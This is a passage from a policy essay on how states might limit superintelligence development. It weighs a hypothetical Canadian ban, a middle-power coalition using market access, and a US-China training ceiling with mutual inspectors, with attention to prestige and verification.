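Suppose Canada passes a law in 2027 against developing superintelligence on its territory, and invites foreign inspectors into its largest data centres. Canada would be a plausible candidate to do this because it signed both the Call for Control and the Paris Call, the Canadian AI company Cohere also signed the Paris Call, and its politicians could present the law as a continuation of the country's nuclear history.

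Compliance with the law would be fairly easy to check, because Canada has few data centres large enough to matter. Canada would give up little, because its companies are not close to building superintelligence, although it would lose some investment and researchers to the United States. Norway, Finland and many campaigners would praise the law, and many Canadians might too.

The praise probably wouldn't change Canada's rank. Washington would probably show little interest, as it did after Pierre Trudeau's speech in 1978, or be annoyed if the law obstructed American companies. The UN might also be less enthusiastic than Canada hoped. In September 2026 Guterres warned that voluntary pauses that are "isolated, unverifiable and unevenly applied" would not solve the problem, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). A Canadian pause would be verifiable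 but still isolated. American and Chinese companies would carry on, so Canadians would face almost the same danger as before.

Canada would do better acting with other countries. In late 2025 Alex Amadori and several co-authors proposed that middle powers form a coalition against superintelligence and use their combined economic weight to press the superpowers to join. Politicians have begun to talk about using similar leverage for milder aims. Macron told the Bridgetown summit that companies should have to accept the Paris Call's principles to gain access to markets. allAfrica reported that Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, wanted the right to cut off a foreign AI model in an emergency to be "a condition of the sale".

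Denying a company its customers would put more pressure on it than a neighbouring country's good example. Standing could still help hold together a coalition of states that did this. The founders would get credit for being first, as Canada did with landmines, and later members would join partly to avoid looking irresponsible. But the United States could offer individual members better access to its models if they left, and a government that had joined mainly to be admired would be tempted to accept.

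### Washington and Beijing announce a limit

If the American and Chinese presidents jointly announced a ceiling on AI training, with inspectors from each country in the other's data centres, their restraint would be significant because both countries have a great deal to give up. Each could also insist that the other stop first or at the same time, as China did with the other nuclear powers before it stopped nuclear testing.

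A joint announcement would solve the main problem of prestige, since neither country would fall behind the other. At home, the American president could say that the United States had been so far ahead that it could set the terms, and the Chinese president could say that Washington had finally treated China as an equal. In Scher and colleagues' draft agreement, the two countries are the first members of the governing council, which would give them a formal rank that no other country had.

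Both governments show small signs of liking this role. In September 2026 they agreed to set up a dialogue on AI and a channel for warning each other of serious incidents. Bessent said the dialogue would show how two countries could combine competition with "the responsibilities of leadership", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). On 20 November, after the two presidents met in Shenzhen, he announced that they had agreed to keep humans involved in major military decisions that use AI, and he counted this among the main achievements of Trump's trip, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

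These agreements show that politicians will take credit for restraint, but not that either country would slow down to earn it. In the same interview, Bessent said that American companies had to keep their lead, and Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. The agreement on military decisions restricts how the armed forces use AI but doesn't limit its capabilities. Both governments may find that such agreements bring them enough praise, and that a ceiling on training would bring only a little more while requiring a far greater sacrifice.

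For that reason, fear would probably have to drive the two governments to negotiate, perhaps after a serious accident. Standing could then make the agreement easier to announce and defend. A president who had boasted of being far ahead could present the limit as a victory, just as disarmament diplomacy helped Swedish politicians save face.

Other countries might admire the agreement less than its makers did. A council led by the United States and China would divide the world into two classes, as the NPT did. Guterres already complains that the capacity to turn AI into a weapon is concentrated in two countries. Governments that had spent heavily on their own models would give them up under pressure from the two countries that had created most of the danger.

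Shared credit would also give each side a reason to hide violations. A leader whose place in history rested on the agreement would find it painful to admit that one of the country's laboratories had broken it, just as Gorbachev found it painful to admit to the Soviet biological weapons programme. Inspectors would therefore have to be able to find a secret training run without the host government's help.
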